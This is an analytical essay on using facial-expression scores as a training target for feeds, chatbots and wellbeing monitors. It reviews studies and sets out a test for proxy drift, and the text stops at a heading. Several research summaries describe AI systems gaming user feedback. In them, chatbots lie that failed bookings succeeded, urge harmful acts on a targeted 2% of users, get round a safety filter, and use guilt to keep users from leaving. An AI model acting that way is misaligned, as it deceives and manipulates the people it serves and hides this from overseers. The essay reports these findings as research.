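| Failure | With extreme capability | In an ordinary product |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets something its training didn't cover | It counts molecular smileys as smiles | It counts the grimaces in a new video craze as smiles |
| Smiles are cheaper to get without happiness | The machine paralyses faces | The feed fills up with laughing faces and startling clips |
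| The system works well until it has more options | It pleases people until it can overpower them | It does well in a pilot with 500 videos and badly with 50 million |
| The system changes people to suit the target | It rewires them to be easily satisfied | It gets viewers used to clips that produce a quick laugh |

### Machines that learned from faces

Several teams have trained machines on facial reactions, with some success. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) simulated an artificial hand that had to choose the right grip for each object. A user could press a button to punish a wrong choice. One version of the program also tracked the user's brows and mouth through a webcam and learned which expressions tended to come before a punishment.

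When every object was new, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times with the version that used facial expressions and 623.6 times with the version that didn't. The program had learned to keep changing grips until the user's face showed approval. When there were only two grips to choose from, using facial expressions gave no advantage. The experiment had just one user, who was well trained and told to be as expressive as possible. The program learned from the button presses what the expressions meant, so it didn't have to assume that a smile meant happiness.

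Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used people's spontaneous facial reactions to improve a program that draws sketches. In a small pilot study, people's ratings of the sketches correlated at .55 with how amused they looked and −.58 with how hard they seemed to be concentrating. The researchers then recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches and trained the program to produce sketches that would make people show more amusement and contentment and less concentration and sadness.

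New viewers looked more amused and less sad when they saw the retrained program's drawings. In a separate test, people preferred its sketches to the original program's 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). This is good evidence that the training improved the drawings, because the researchers hadn't trained the program on these choices.

The researchers also found problems with using facial expressions as a signal. People smiled at the idea of a computer drawing and at their own faces on the webcam, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Viewers looked sadder as they saw more sketches, so the same drawing could score differently early and late in a session. The program also seemed to have learned that people smile more at cats with big smiling faces. Viewers may like those cats, but a program that kept optimizing for smiles might draw smiling faces regardless of what people asked for.

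In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to estimate from people's faces and head movements whether a simulated taxi had just gained or lost money. They didn't tell people that a system would learn from their faces. Seventeen participants watched the taxi collect passengers and hit obstacles, and their pay depended on how well it did. The team then tested the network live on ten new people, with the taxi adjusting its driving to their reactions. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi did better than one that moved at random.

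The network also transferred to a robot that sorted rubbish. When the researchers combined all the observers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight of the robot's attempts correlated at .70 with the correct ranking. People found these faces hard to read. When six of the researchers tried to rank the taxi's events from the participants' reactions, only one did clearly better than chance.

All three experiments used faces to infer something else, such as which grip the user wanted or whether the taxi had earned money. The taxi could change an observer's expression only by driving well or badly. A feed with millions of videos has far more ways to produce a smile, so these successes are weak evidence of what would happen if a company optimized its users' smiles for a year.

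### Language models trained on hearts and approval

The closest recent work on language models uses casual reactions other than facial expressions. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), for instance, trains a reward model (a model that scores possible answers) on users' mouse and eye movements.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test, which was run on real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can add a heart to the chatbot's messages, and do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had been directly optimized for hearts, the model's average scores had a correlation of .95 with how often users gave them.

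The team then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on predicted hearts, and tested each one live on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they end a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one in the training data. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and in one example it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

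Hearts were so rare that a rise of 28% meant only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The most heavily trained version said "bye" about 2,080 more times over the same number of messages, or 74 more times for each extra heart. Some of those goodbyes were no doubt appropriate. The helpfulness figures also come from another reward model, so they don't show how much worse off users were. The reward model for hearts correctly predicted that they would increase, but its correlation of .95 didn't indicate how the chatbot would get them.

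Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for more serious harm. They repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, to agree with extreme political opinions, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, if those users would reward the encouragement.

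In one test, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would probably have seen little wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed most of the problem.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples made little difference to the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

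Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, so their results don't show how common such users are or how much harm a real product would do. They do show that a system trained this way can learn to find and exploit a small group. This matters for face scores because a camera would constantly show the system who reacts to what. If 2% of users smiled most at videos that made their lives worse, a personalized feed could learn to show those videos only to them.

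*RLHS* (2025) trained language models on users' immediate ratings in a simulated marketplace. Satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the advice fell sharply, partly because the models made false claims about products, such as that one had 8K resolution. Training the models on ratings that took later outcomes into account increased the real value of their advice. A face score is about as immediate as a rating can be, so optimizing it could fail in the same way.

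*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) measured how people responded to manipulative messages from language models. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which lasted at least a week, and people who saw such messages repeatedly recovered less well. Vulnerability depended on the wording and the situation, and wasn't necessarily a fixed trait. If it isn't fixed, a company can't protect its users just by identifying a vulnerable 2% in advance, because other users may become vulnerable later, for example after bad news.

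### Whether making people smile makes them happier

The facial feedback hypothesis holds that smiling itself makes people happier. In a famous 1988 experiment, people rated cartoons while holding a pen either in their teeth, which pulls the mouth into something like a smile, or in their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen in their teeth found the cartoons funnier. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment, and none found a significant effect. A company therefore could not rely on this experiment to argue that even easily produced smiles do users some good.

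*A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature* (Coles, 2017) combined 286 results from 136 studies that used many different methods. On average, changing people's expressions changed their feelings by 0.20 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, a person who poses a smile would report feeling happier than a person who doesn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if smiling did nothing. The results varied a lot between studies.

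The Many Smiles Collaboration, which included supporters and critics of the hypothesis, published a larger test in 2022 with 3,878 participants in 19 countries. People felt somewhat happier when they copied a smile from a photograph or followed instructions to move their facial muscles into one. The evidence for the pen method was less conclusive. The effect therefore seems real but small, and may depend partly on people knowing that they are smiling.

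A face score also requires a camera, and it is uncertain whether a camera weakens the effect. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* (Ras, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Noah and others in which the pen made cartoons funnier only when no camera was present. Ras and colleagues hid the camera in their own experiment for this reason. But when Coles tested 11 possible explanations for the differences between studies, whether people knew they were being filmed was not among the three that made a difference.

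Even without this problem, the facial feedback effect is too small to justify using smiles as a target. Suppose a system gets people to smile without giving them any other reason to be happy, and this raises their smile score by two standard deviations. Based on the original correlation of .30, we would expect happiness to rise by 0.60 standard deviations, but facial feedback would raise it by only about 0.20. The pen experiments also measured how funny people found a cartoon while they held the pose. They didn't test whether a month of extra smiles would make anyone more satisfied with life.

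### Users who know the camera is scoring them

People can also change the score themselves. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, asked 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum to train a computer character in a version of Super Mario by pressing keys for good and bad moves. The researchers told some of them that their facial expressions would also count, but only the key presses did. Some also saw how their friends or family were doing, which made the task competitive.

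The researchers then tested how well software could tell from a person's face whether they had pressed the key for good or bad. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| | Not told that faces counted | Told that faces counted |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 66% | 70% |
| Competition | 73% | 78% |

People who thought their faces counted moved their mouths more, and the researchers concluded that they were exaggerating. They wanted the character to learn, and exaggerating made their expressions easier to read. A developer could reasonably use this kind of cooperation, but the software would then be measuring deliberate signals, which may not match what people feel.

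Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change those reactions to manipulate it. Suppose a wellness app interrupts its users with breathing exercises whenever they look unhappy. One user, like the person in the earlier example, is happy 40% of the time and smiles 18 times in every 100 moments. Once she works out how the app behaves, she starts smiling in 25% of her unhappy moments instead of 10% to avoid the interruptions. Her score rises from 18 to 27 although she is no happier, and the chance that she is happy when she smiles falls from 67% to 44%.

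The app's makers might see the higher score as proof that the exercises work. Collecting the validation data again before launch wouldn't reveal the problem, because users have no reason to control their expressions until the score affects what happens to them.

### A test for drift

To test whether a facial expression score still measures wellbeing when a system optimizes it, a developer can check whether the score and people's own reports of their wellbeing rise together. This takes longer than validating the score once, but each step uses ordinary methods.

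1. **Collect self-reports that the system never sees.** Ask users at random times how they feel, including when they aren't using the product, and ask about life satisfaction every month. Keep the answers out of the training data, and don't use them to choose between versions of the system, or they will become another target.
2. **Assign users to versions at random.** One group gets the existing product, and the others get versions that optimize the score weakly and strongly. Meta's chatbot said "bye" more often as the weight on hearts increased, and a test at one strength could have missed this pattern.
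3. **Tell every group the same thing about the camera.** Otherwise, a difference between the groups could come from users managing their faces.
4. **Write down the expected gain in advance.** If one standard deviation on the score normally goes with 0.30 in reported happiness, a rise of 0.50 in the score should bring a rise of 0.15. The gap between this figure and the actual change in reports is the drift. Decide beforehand how large a gap will stop the trial.
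5. **Recruit enough people.** For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 16/d² people. That is roughly 700 for a difference of 0.15 in happiness. If happiness correlates .50 with wellbeing, the expected gain in wellbeing is only 0.075, which requires about 2,800.
6. **Look for people who got much worse.** If 98% of users gain 0.10 and 2% lose 2 full standard deviations, the average still rises by about 0.06. Compare how many people in each group had a large fall, and read what the system showed them.
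7. **Keep measuring.** Repeat the comparison whenever the system is retrained or gets new kinds of content, and ask people again some weeks after they stop using it.

The table shows how a developer might read the results, using the expected gain of 0.15 from the fourth step.

| Change in score | Change in reported happiness | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | +0.15 | The link has held at this strength of optimization |
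| +0.50 | +0.03 | Most of the extra smiles have come from something other than happiness |
| +0.50 | −0.10 | The system has replaced things that made people happier with things that make them smile |
| 0 | +0.15 | People feel better in ways that their faces don't show |

A team that looked only at the score would consider the first three results equally successful. It would abandon the change that produced the fourth, even though that change helped people as much as the first one did.

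## Applying the checks to recommenders, companion chatbots and monitors

A developer can run this test for drift only on a system that optimizes a face score, and the documented ones are research prototypes. One was a robot that taught children a second language. According to Jaques and colleagues, Goren Gordon and others rewarded the robot when the children's faces looked pleasant and engaged, so that it would learn to hold their attention. Feeds, companion apps and voice assistants mostly analyze clicks, text or voice, and some systems that do analyze faces aren't designed to change users' expressions. The evidence on these products comes from experiments in some cases and only from a company's description in others.

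### Recommenders

Video feeds learn mainly from what people do. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short-video recommendation, cites work on predicting watch time, correcting for video length, and learning from surveys and negative feedback. Recommenders that infer emotions often do so from text. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) cites a music recommender that uses microblog posts and a drug recommender that uses the sentiment of reviews. It also cites a music player that reads the listener's face.

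A company could add faces to a feed as follows.

1. Film some viewers and score each reaction relative to that person's usual expression, as Jaques and colleagues did with sketches, because resting faces differ.
2. Train a model to predict the reaction from the video itself.
3. Add the prediction to the number that the feed ranks by:

rank score = predicted seconds watched + w × predicted chance of a smile

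The weight w sets how many seconds of watch time a smile counts for. Suppose a viewer would probably watch one video for 40 seconds, with a 10% chance of smiling, and another for 30 seconds, with a 60% chance. If w is 0, the feed shows the first video. If w is 30, it shows the second, which scores 48 to the first video's 43.

Because of the second step, most users would never be on camera. Jaques's team trained one network to predict viewers' reactions from the string of numbers that encoded each sketch, and another to alter those numbers so that the predicted reaction improved. The program could then produce new sketches without further facial data. Applying this to a commercial feed is hypothetical, but the feed could optimize the predicted smiles of a billion people after filming a few thousand, and an inspector who checked only whether the app used the camera would miss it. The company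 wouldn't need emotion labels either, since Cui and colleagues mapped facial features to reward values without classifying the expression.

The signal would also be noisy. Li and colleagues trained their game character on feedback that software predicted from people's faces. In the three conditions where the predictions were least accurate, the character did only slightly better than with random feedback. In the fourth, where the predictions were right almost 80% of the time, it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the feedback people gave by pressing keys. Averaging over millions of viewers wouldn't correct a consistent mistake. Jaques and colleagues cite research by Hoque and Picard in which people tended to smile when they were frustrated, so a feed that counted those smiles as enjoyment would learn to frustrate people.

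### Advertising

Advertising researchers have better evidence that faces are informative, at least about responses to advertisements. In *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects*, Höfling and Alpers (2023) showed 219 people eight commercials each from a set of 64 award-winning ones. Participants rated the joy they felt and how much they liked each commercial. Before and after watching, they also rated the brand and how likely they were to buy from it. The researchers measured participants' facial movements with FaceReader.

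The table shows how much of the variation in these ratings the models explained, using each person's average facial movements during a commercial.

| Rating | Face | Participants' other ratings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 37.3% | – | – |
| Liking of the commercial | 25.0% | 44.5% | 45.5% |
| Change in liking of the brand | 5.7% | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Change in intention to buy | 5.5% | 26.2% | 27.5% |

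Every model also included the participant's gender and the commercial they saw, so the "face" column overstates what the face alone contributed. Even so, 37.3% is a good result for joy.

Adding facial movements to models that already included self-reports brought only a tiny improvement in Höfling and Alpers's study. Some of the movements remained statistically significant, and Höfling and Alpers conclude that faces add information beyond self-reports. But on the paper's two measures of fit that penalize extra variables, the self-reports alone did better.

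Smiling also correlated less strongly with viewers' answers when the questions were less directly about the experience of watching. Across the 64 commercials, the average peak intensity of viewers' smiles correlated .72 with joy, .39 with liking the commercial, .16 with the change in liking the brand and .05 with the change in intention to buy. Satisfaction with life is even further removed from the experience of watching a two-minute video than an opinion of a brand is.

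Predicting whether someone likes a commercial is easier than measuring wellbeing. The commercial causes the smile and viewers give their opinion of it immediately, whereas wellbeing depends on sleep, money, friends and much else that happens off camera. The study's conditions were also unusually favourable. Participants sat in even light without glasses, and the researchers calibrated the software to each person's neutral face and dropped 38 of the 257 volunteers because the software couldn't track them properly. Most of the commercials were pleasant too, so the study is weak evidence of how well the face reveals sadness or worry.

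Höfling and Alpers recommend the technology for optimizing advertisements. This might produce commercials that people enjoy more, which is a reasonable goal and doesn't require any claim about wellbeing. It could fail by producing a funny commercial that doesn't sell the product. Maximizing smiles might not maximize enjoyment, because joy was highest when the average smile intensity was moderate.

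Jaques's *SmileTracker* describes an early design for software that saves a photo and a screenshot whenever a computer user smiles at the screen, so that the user can look through them later. Jaques hypothesized that this would improve people's mood and therefore their wellbeing, but gives no results. One clear advantage over a feed is that the user can see from the screenshot whether they were enjoying a joke or being polite to their boss. To test the hypothesis, a researcher could randomly assign people to review either these screenshots or ones from random moments. Without the second group, the researcher couldn't tell whether any benefit came from seeing the moments when people smiled or just from taking a few minutes to look back over the day.

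### Chatbots that read text and voice

Hume AI, founded by Alan Cowen, has come closest to promising a commercial system that optimizes users' emotions. In *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution quoted a headline from the company's website about teaching AI to make people happy. USV (2023), a venture capital firm that invested in Hume AI, presented this as an alternative to optimizing for engagement. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* describes a voice interface that learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction".

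That interface works mainly from the voice. Contrary Research says it takes in live audio and returns speech, a transcript and measures of vocal expression. Hume has sold facial measurement separately, although Tech Brew (2025) reported that the company's technology would also try to read and respond to facial expressions.

Cowen argues that emotional reactions reveal what people want. In an interview with Every, he said that a person's preference is whatever will make them happier, more amused or more awestruck. This is plausible for choosing a song but less so for visiting a grieving friend, which someone may want to do without expecting to enjoy it. In its description of the interface, Hume doesn't specify how it measures happiness or whether it checks on users after the conversation ends.

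eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reports that Cowen and several engineers left for Google DeepMind in January 2026 as part of a licensing agreement. Hume AI now sells tools for developing and evaluating voice systems, including measures of vocal expression and feedback from trained raters. There are no published results for assessing its promise to optimize for happiness.

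Hume's backers have a point about engagement. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai respond when a user tries to leave. These apps work mainly through text, and most make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their owners benefit when people stay longer. In the study, GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion used an emotional tactic to try to keep the user there, such as making them feel guilty or mentioning a selfie they might like to see.

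In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that judged its chatbot by minutes of use would have counted the extra time as success, even when anger caused it.

A face score might have caught some of this, if angry users smiled less. It would probably do worse with curiosity, since someone waiting to see a selfie may look happy. A chatbot that people enjoy can still be bad for them if it replaces other things in their lives.

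The best evidence on that possibility comes from a trial by OpenAI and MIT, which used text and voice but no cameras. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice, and to one of three types of conversation.

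People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those with text. But in both groups, people who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start.

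The comparison at equal usage times may make the engaging voice look better than it was, because that voice led people to talk for longer and the comparison leaves out any harm from the extra minutes. But participants chose how long to talk, so a lonely month may have caused the heavy use. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

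Fang and colleagues also found that personal conversations, such as those about what someone was grateful for, left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than conversations on a topic of their choice. A single happiness score would hide this trade-off. The trial is suggestive evidence that an appealing chatbot could do well on every measure taken during the conversation while its users saw less of their friends. A developer could detect this only by asking users about their lives outside the conversation.

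### Agents that respond to a face

An agent can respond to a user's expression without trying to improve it. For example, an adaptive agent might speak more gently when a user looks sad, even though its training doesn't depend on whether the user cheers up. If its reward depended on the user's next expression, it might learn to tell a joke instead, or to avoid sad subjects altogether.

Sympatheia is adaptive in this sense. Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sympatheia*, describe a voice assistant that infers feelings from speech and can also take an estimate from a camera, from bodily sensors or from the user's own words. The estimate consists of two numbers, for how pleasant and how activated the user feels. To get them from a face, software multiplies the probability of each emotion by that emotion's position on the scale and adds up the results:

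estimated pleasantness = Σ (probability of emotion × pleasantness of emotion)

If a face is 75% likely to be sad (pleasantness −0.8) and 25% likely to be neutral (pleasantness 0), its estimated pleasantness is −0.6. Dindar and colleagues trained the assistant on about 18,000 synthetic exchanges to give a suitable reply for each emotion. This training did not reward it for making anyone happier.

In a live test of the assistant, ten people acted out emotions for a webcam while saying something neutral. Another AI model rated the assistant's empathy at 3.39 out of 5 when the assistant had an estimate of the person's emotion from their face, and 1.98 when it didn't. But acted emotions are easier to read than spontaneous ones. The ratings also used the emotion each person had been told to act as the standard, so the test can't show how often the assistant would misread a real user.

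Written descriptions of how someone felt raised the rating by slightly more, from 1.63 to 3.57. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between their results means little. But a user willing to type "I'm worn out" may not need the camera. Dindar and colleagues' best argument for reading faces is that people often speak in a neutral tone and don't say how they feel.

*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) comes closer to optimizing the user's state. Its software scores a webcam image for seven emotions and uses the scores to estimate whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. It can then change how a language model is answering, even halfway through a reply, by switching to an example, an analogy, simpler words, a summary or a more supportive tone. The rule for choosing between these changes is rewarded when the user seems engaged and penalized when they seem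 confused, frustrated or bored. A small penalty for each change discourages constant switching.

Aura therefore fits the definition of an affect-optimizing system if engagement counts as a feeling. But Schuchert and Holz derived the rule in advance from about 25,000 conversations generated by GPT-4o. Aura never learned from real people which replies produced an engaged look, so it could not discover tricks that change only facial expressions. Retraining it on its users' reactions would remove that protection.

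Twenty people compared Aura with GPT-4o and with an unmodified version of the Llama 3 model it was built on.

| | Aura | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in conversation | 73 seconds | 100 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Gain in self-rated understanding (maximum 1) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers on a quiz | 89.3% | 89.8% | 90.4% |

Aura saved participants time without noticeably hurting their quiz results, and 11 of the 20 liked it best. They reported slightly less frustration and confusion with Aura, but those differences could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the camera helped. Participants praised Aura for being concise, and a system that switched to summaries and examples at random might have been just as concise. Schuchert and Holz reasoned that removing any part of Aura would turn it back into the ordinary model, but they could have tested the camera's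 effect by keeping every part and feeding Aura video of another user's face.

The newest commercial example is Emma, an animated character that Nuance Labs released on November 9, 2026. Former Apple researchers founded the company in early 2025. Its model processes and produces conversational cues at the same time, according to *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression* (Schlosser, 2026). In *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), Nuance Labs reports that the timing of the model's replies overlapped with that of real people by 89%, compared with 35% for the next closest system. The company based Emma's expressions on one actress, partly because Le Mau's study had found that actors portray the same emotion in different ways.

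These goals concern how Emma behaves, and none requires the user to smile. Nuance Labs also designed Emma to disagree with people, because training on users' preferences tends to reward agreement. If the company, or a customer building on its model, began comparing versions by how much users smiled, a more cheerful Emma could score higher just by getting people to smile back, even if nobody enjoyed the conversation more. This risk is hypothetical, and it would also apply to customers of Interhuman, a Copenhagen company that, according to Tech.eu's *Interhuman AI wants to teach AI what humans say without words* (2026), is developing models to interpret tone of voice and body language.

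### Monitors that report to their owner

A face score is easiest to justify in a phone app that only shows the user a trend. The app cannot act to raise the score, it can compare the user's score with their past scores, and the user usually knows what was happening that week. The amount of evidence the app needs depends on the wording of its report.

| What the app tells its owner | What has to be true |
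|---|---|
| "You smiled less at your phone this month" | The camera and the software detect smiles consistently |
| "You were less happy when using your phone" | This person's smiles also follow their feelings |
| "You were less happy this month" | Moments on the phone also represent the rest of the month |
| "Your life is going less well" | Their feelings also reflect how they judge their life |

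Google's network could probably support the first statement for many people, if the lighting and the way they hold their phones don't change much. The second needs a few weeks of the owner's own ratings. MoodCam's modest results suggest that the app would often misjudge a single day. A watch can't record its owner's face, so it would have to rely on signals such as pulse or sweat, which are better measures of how activated someone is than of how pleasant they feel.

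Alerts are harder to justify than a graph. Suppose an app warns its owner whenever their weekly score falls two standard deviations below normal. If the scores follow a bell curve, this will happen in 2.3% of ordinary weeks, or about once a year. If the owner has a real slump in 4% of weeks and the app detects 30% of those, only 35% of its warnings will be right. A false warning is a small nuisance to an owner who feels fine, but it could do much more damage if it went to an employer or an insurer.

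Developers have good reasons to want to measure facial expression. Höfling and Alpers point out that facial coding takes no effort from users and captures moment-to-moment changes, while a rating given afterwards may depend too heavily on how the experience ended. People also get tired of answering questions, and someone who is becoming depressed may stop answering when the answers matter most. A camera could fill the gaps between self-reports, and a sudden change in expression could be a reason to ask sooner.

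The argument is more compelling for people who can't report their feelings, such as babies and some people with severe dementia. Relatives and nurses already have to guess how they feel from their appearance and behaviour, so the app needs only to improve on that guess. But nobody can check its scores against the person's own account, and a formula based on healthy adults may not suit them. A carer could instead list events that the person usually seeks out or resists, such as a favourite song or a painful change of dressing, and check whether the scores differ between the two kinds. If they do, the carer could reasonably use the score as one more clue, but a smile detected by the software wouldn't justify overruling a nurse who thinks the person is in pain.

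Hume lists patient monitoring, student wellbeing and coaching for sales staff among the possible uses of its measurement tools. In most of these, someone other than the person on camera would receive the score, and might have power over that person. A student who knows that a teacher can see a "boredom" reading has a reason to look interested. The law also limits some of these uses.

### How the products compare

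| Product | What it reads | What it optimizes | Evidence so far | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-video feed | Clicks and watch time | Mainly predicted behaviour | None for ranking by faces | If it added faces, clips that get smiles without enjoyment |
| Advertising test | Viewers' faces | Nothing automatically, since advertisers choose | Faces track joy at pleasant commercials fairly well | A funny commercial that sells nothing |
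| Companion app | Mainly text | Companies profit from longer use | Some tactics keep people talking without enjoyment | A user who enjoys every chat and loses touch with friends |
| Hume's voice interface | Mainly voice | Happiness and satisfaction, by its own description | No published test of users' wellbeing | Pleasant calls that leave problems unsolved |
| Emma | Sound and video | Natural timing and a consistent character | Timing close to that of real people | Users' polite smiles counted as enjoyment |
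| Sympatheia | Voice, with the face optional | Replies that suit the user's feelings | Better replies to acted emotions | Comforting someone who is only concentrating |
| Aura | Face | Inferred engagement, learned from invented conversations | Shorter conversations, but no test of the camera's contribution | Simplifying an answer that the user was enjoying working out |
| Personal monitor | Face | Nothing | Good detection of smiles, modest detection of mood | False warnings and missed slumps |

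An update can move a product from one row to another. Suppose a personal monitor starts suggesting walks, music or calls to friends, and its developer programs it to repeat the suggestions that came before a rise in the owner's smiles. The app would still show the same graph, but it would now be optimizing the score and would need the test for drift.

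## Choosing a better target and staying within the law

A developer who wants a monitor to suggest walks or phone calls needs a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones. If the monitor can too easily make users smile without helping them, the obvious alternative is to ask them. Users can rate how they feel now, complete a monthly wellbeing survey, or judge the next day whether their time was well spent. The developer could also wait for a later outcome, such as a change in depression scores.

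### Four alternatives to a face score

| Target | Cost to users | Delay | Main bias | How a system could raise it without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of current feelings | Several interruptions a day | Seconds | People who are busy or upset may not answer | Ask just after a funny video |
| Wellbeing survey | A few minutes a month | Weeks or months | Mood on the day affects the answers | Drive unhappy users away, or lower people's expectations |
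| Judgement of whether time was well spent | One question about a video or a session | Hours or days | People forget, or give the respectable answer | Favour videos that only seem worthwhile |
| Depression score | A couple of minutes every few weeks | Weeks or months | Most changes have nothing to do with the product | Recruit people at their lowest and take credit when they recover |

A rating of current feelings is the closest substitute for a face score, though it would still undervalue the student nurse's exhausting but worthwhile year. Timing can also easily distort the rating. If a user feels 7 out of 10 after funny videos and 5 at other times, a system that learns to ask only after funny videos will report 7, even though the user feels no better than before. A separate program should therefore pick random times to ask.

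Wellbeing surveys measure the right thing, but they can't show what caused a change. Someone who watches 100 videos a day sees about 3,000 between monthly surveys, so a one-point rise in life satisfaction is almost no evidence of any one video's effect. Surveys are more useful for comparing whole versions of a product, as in the test for drift, but the company has to keep surveying people who leave. If 80 users rate their lives 7 and 20 rate theirs 3, the average is 6.2. If the 20 quit and are no longer surveyed, the average rises to 7 without anyone's life improving.

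Asking whether time was well spent is probably the best of the four for ranking, because the answer can apply to a single video. A viewer can say that a sad documentary was worth watching, even though a smile counter would give it a low score. But people may claim to value what they think they ought to value. If someone says a lecture was worth their time but skips the next one, it's hard to know whether the answer or the behaviour better reflects what they want.

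Depression scores matter more than any of these to someone who is ill. But people often try a new app when they feel unusually bad, and many would have recovered anyway. If a person's score is usually about 10, and they download the app when it reaches 14, the score may return to 10 even if the app does nothing. A company that only compares scores before and after could then claim a four-point improvement. Comparing users with a randomly chosen group without the app would reveal the error. Targeting depression scores also would not reward a system for helping people who have no symptoms but dislike their lives.

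Users' wish to please affects all these answers, probably most when the product itself asks how it did. A companion chatbot that asks "Did I cheer you up?" makes it awkward for the user to say no. A neutral question outside the conversation should get more honest answers. When a company tracks changes over time, it can correct for differences in how people use rating scales by subtracting each person's usual answer, but this correction doesn't work for comparing people.

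These faults are no reason to prefer the face score, which has its own errors in addition to those of the self-reports used to validate it.

### Training a ranking model on a few answers

A platform can't survey viewers about every video, but it can use the answers it collects to predict the rest. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, described this method in a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts time spent on a video as "valued" only if the viewer gives it four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would have rated videos. YouTube keeps some ratings out of the training data to check the predictions.

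A hypothetical feed with 10 million views a day could ask, after one view in 1,000, whether the video was worth the viewer's time. If a fifth of those viewers answered, the feed would collect 2,000 answers a day and 100,000 in 50 days.

1. The developer picks a fifth of the users at random and sets aside all their answers, about 20,000. Splitting by user stops the model from doing well just by remembering a person's tastes.
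2. The model learns from the other 80,000 answers to predict the chance of a "yes" from the video and the viewer's history.
3. The developer compares the predictions with the answers set aside.

| Predicted chance of "yes" | Answers set aside | Said "yes" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,000 | 1,260 | 21% |
| 50% | 9,000 | 4,410 | 49% |
| 80% | 5,000 | 3,950 | 79% |

The predictions are well calibrated. If the developer counts only the 80% group as a predicted "yes", the model is right about 13,280 of the 20,000 answers, or 66%. Always guessing "no" would be right 52% of the time.

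The feed can then rank videos by

predicted seconds watched × predicted chance of "yes"

A video with 60 seconds of predicted watch time and a 20% chance scores 12, and one with 30 seconds and an 80% chance scores 24. Ranking by watch time alone would reverse their order.

A model can pass this check and still make inaccurate predictions for the new feed. The answers set aside came from the old feed, but the new feed picks the videos with the highest predictions, and some of those are high only because the model has overestimated them. In the new feed, perhaps only 68% of viewers would say "yes" to videos with a predicted chance of 80%. The developer has to collect answers from the new feed to find out how accurate the predictions are there.

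The other danger is that people who answer may differ from people who don't. Suppose the feed asks 500 heavy users and 500 light users. Of the heavy users, 30% answer and 80% of those say "yes". Of the light users, 10% answer and 40% of those say "yes". The feed gets 120 + 20 = 140 "yes" answers out of 200, or 70%. If those who answered are typical of their groups, the true figure is 60%. Dividing each group's "yes" answers by its response rate corrects the error:

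(120 / 0.3 + 20 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 60%

This works only if, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to answer. The company can't test that assumption with the answers it set aside, because people who never answer are missing from those too. It could pay a small random sample to answer every question and compare the results.

### What happens when feeds follow stated preferences

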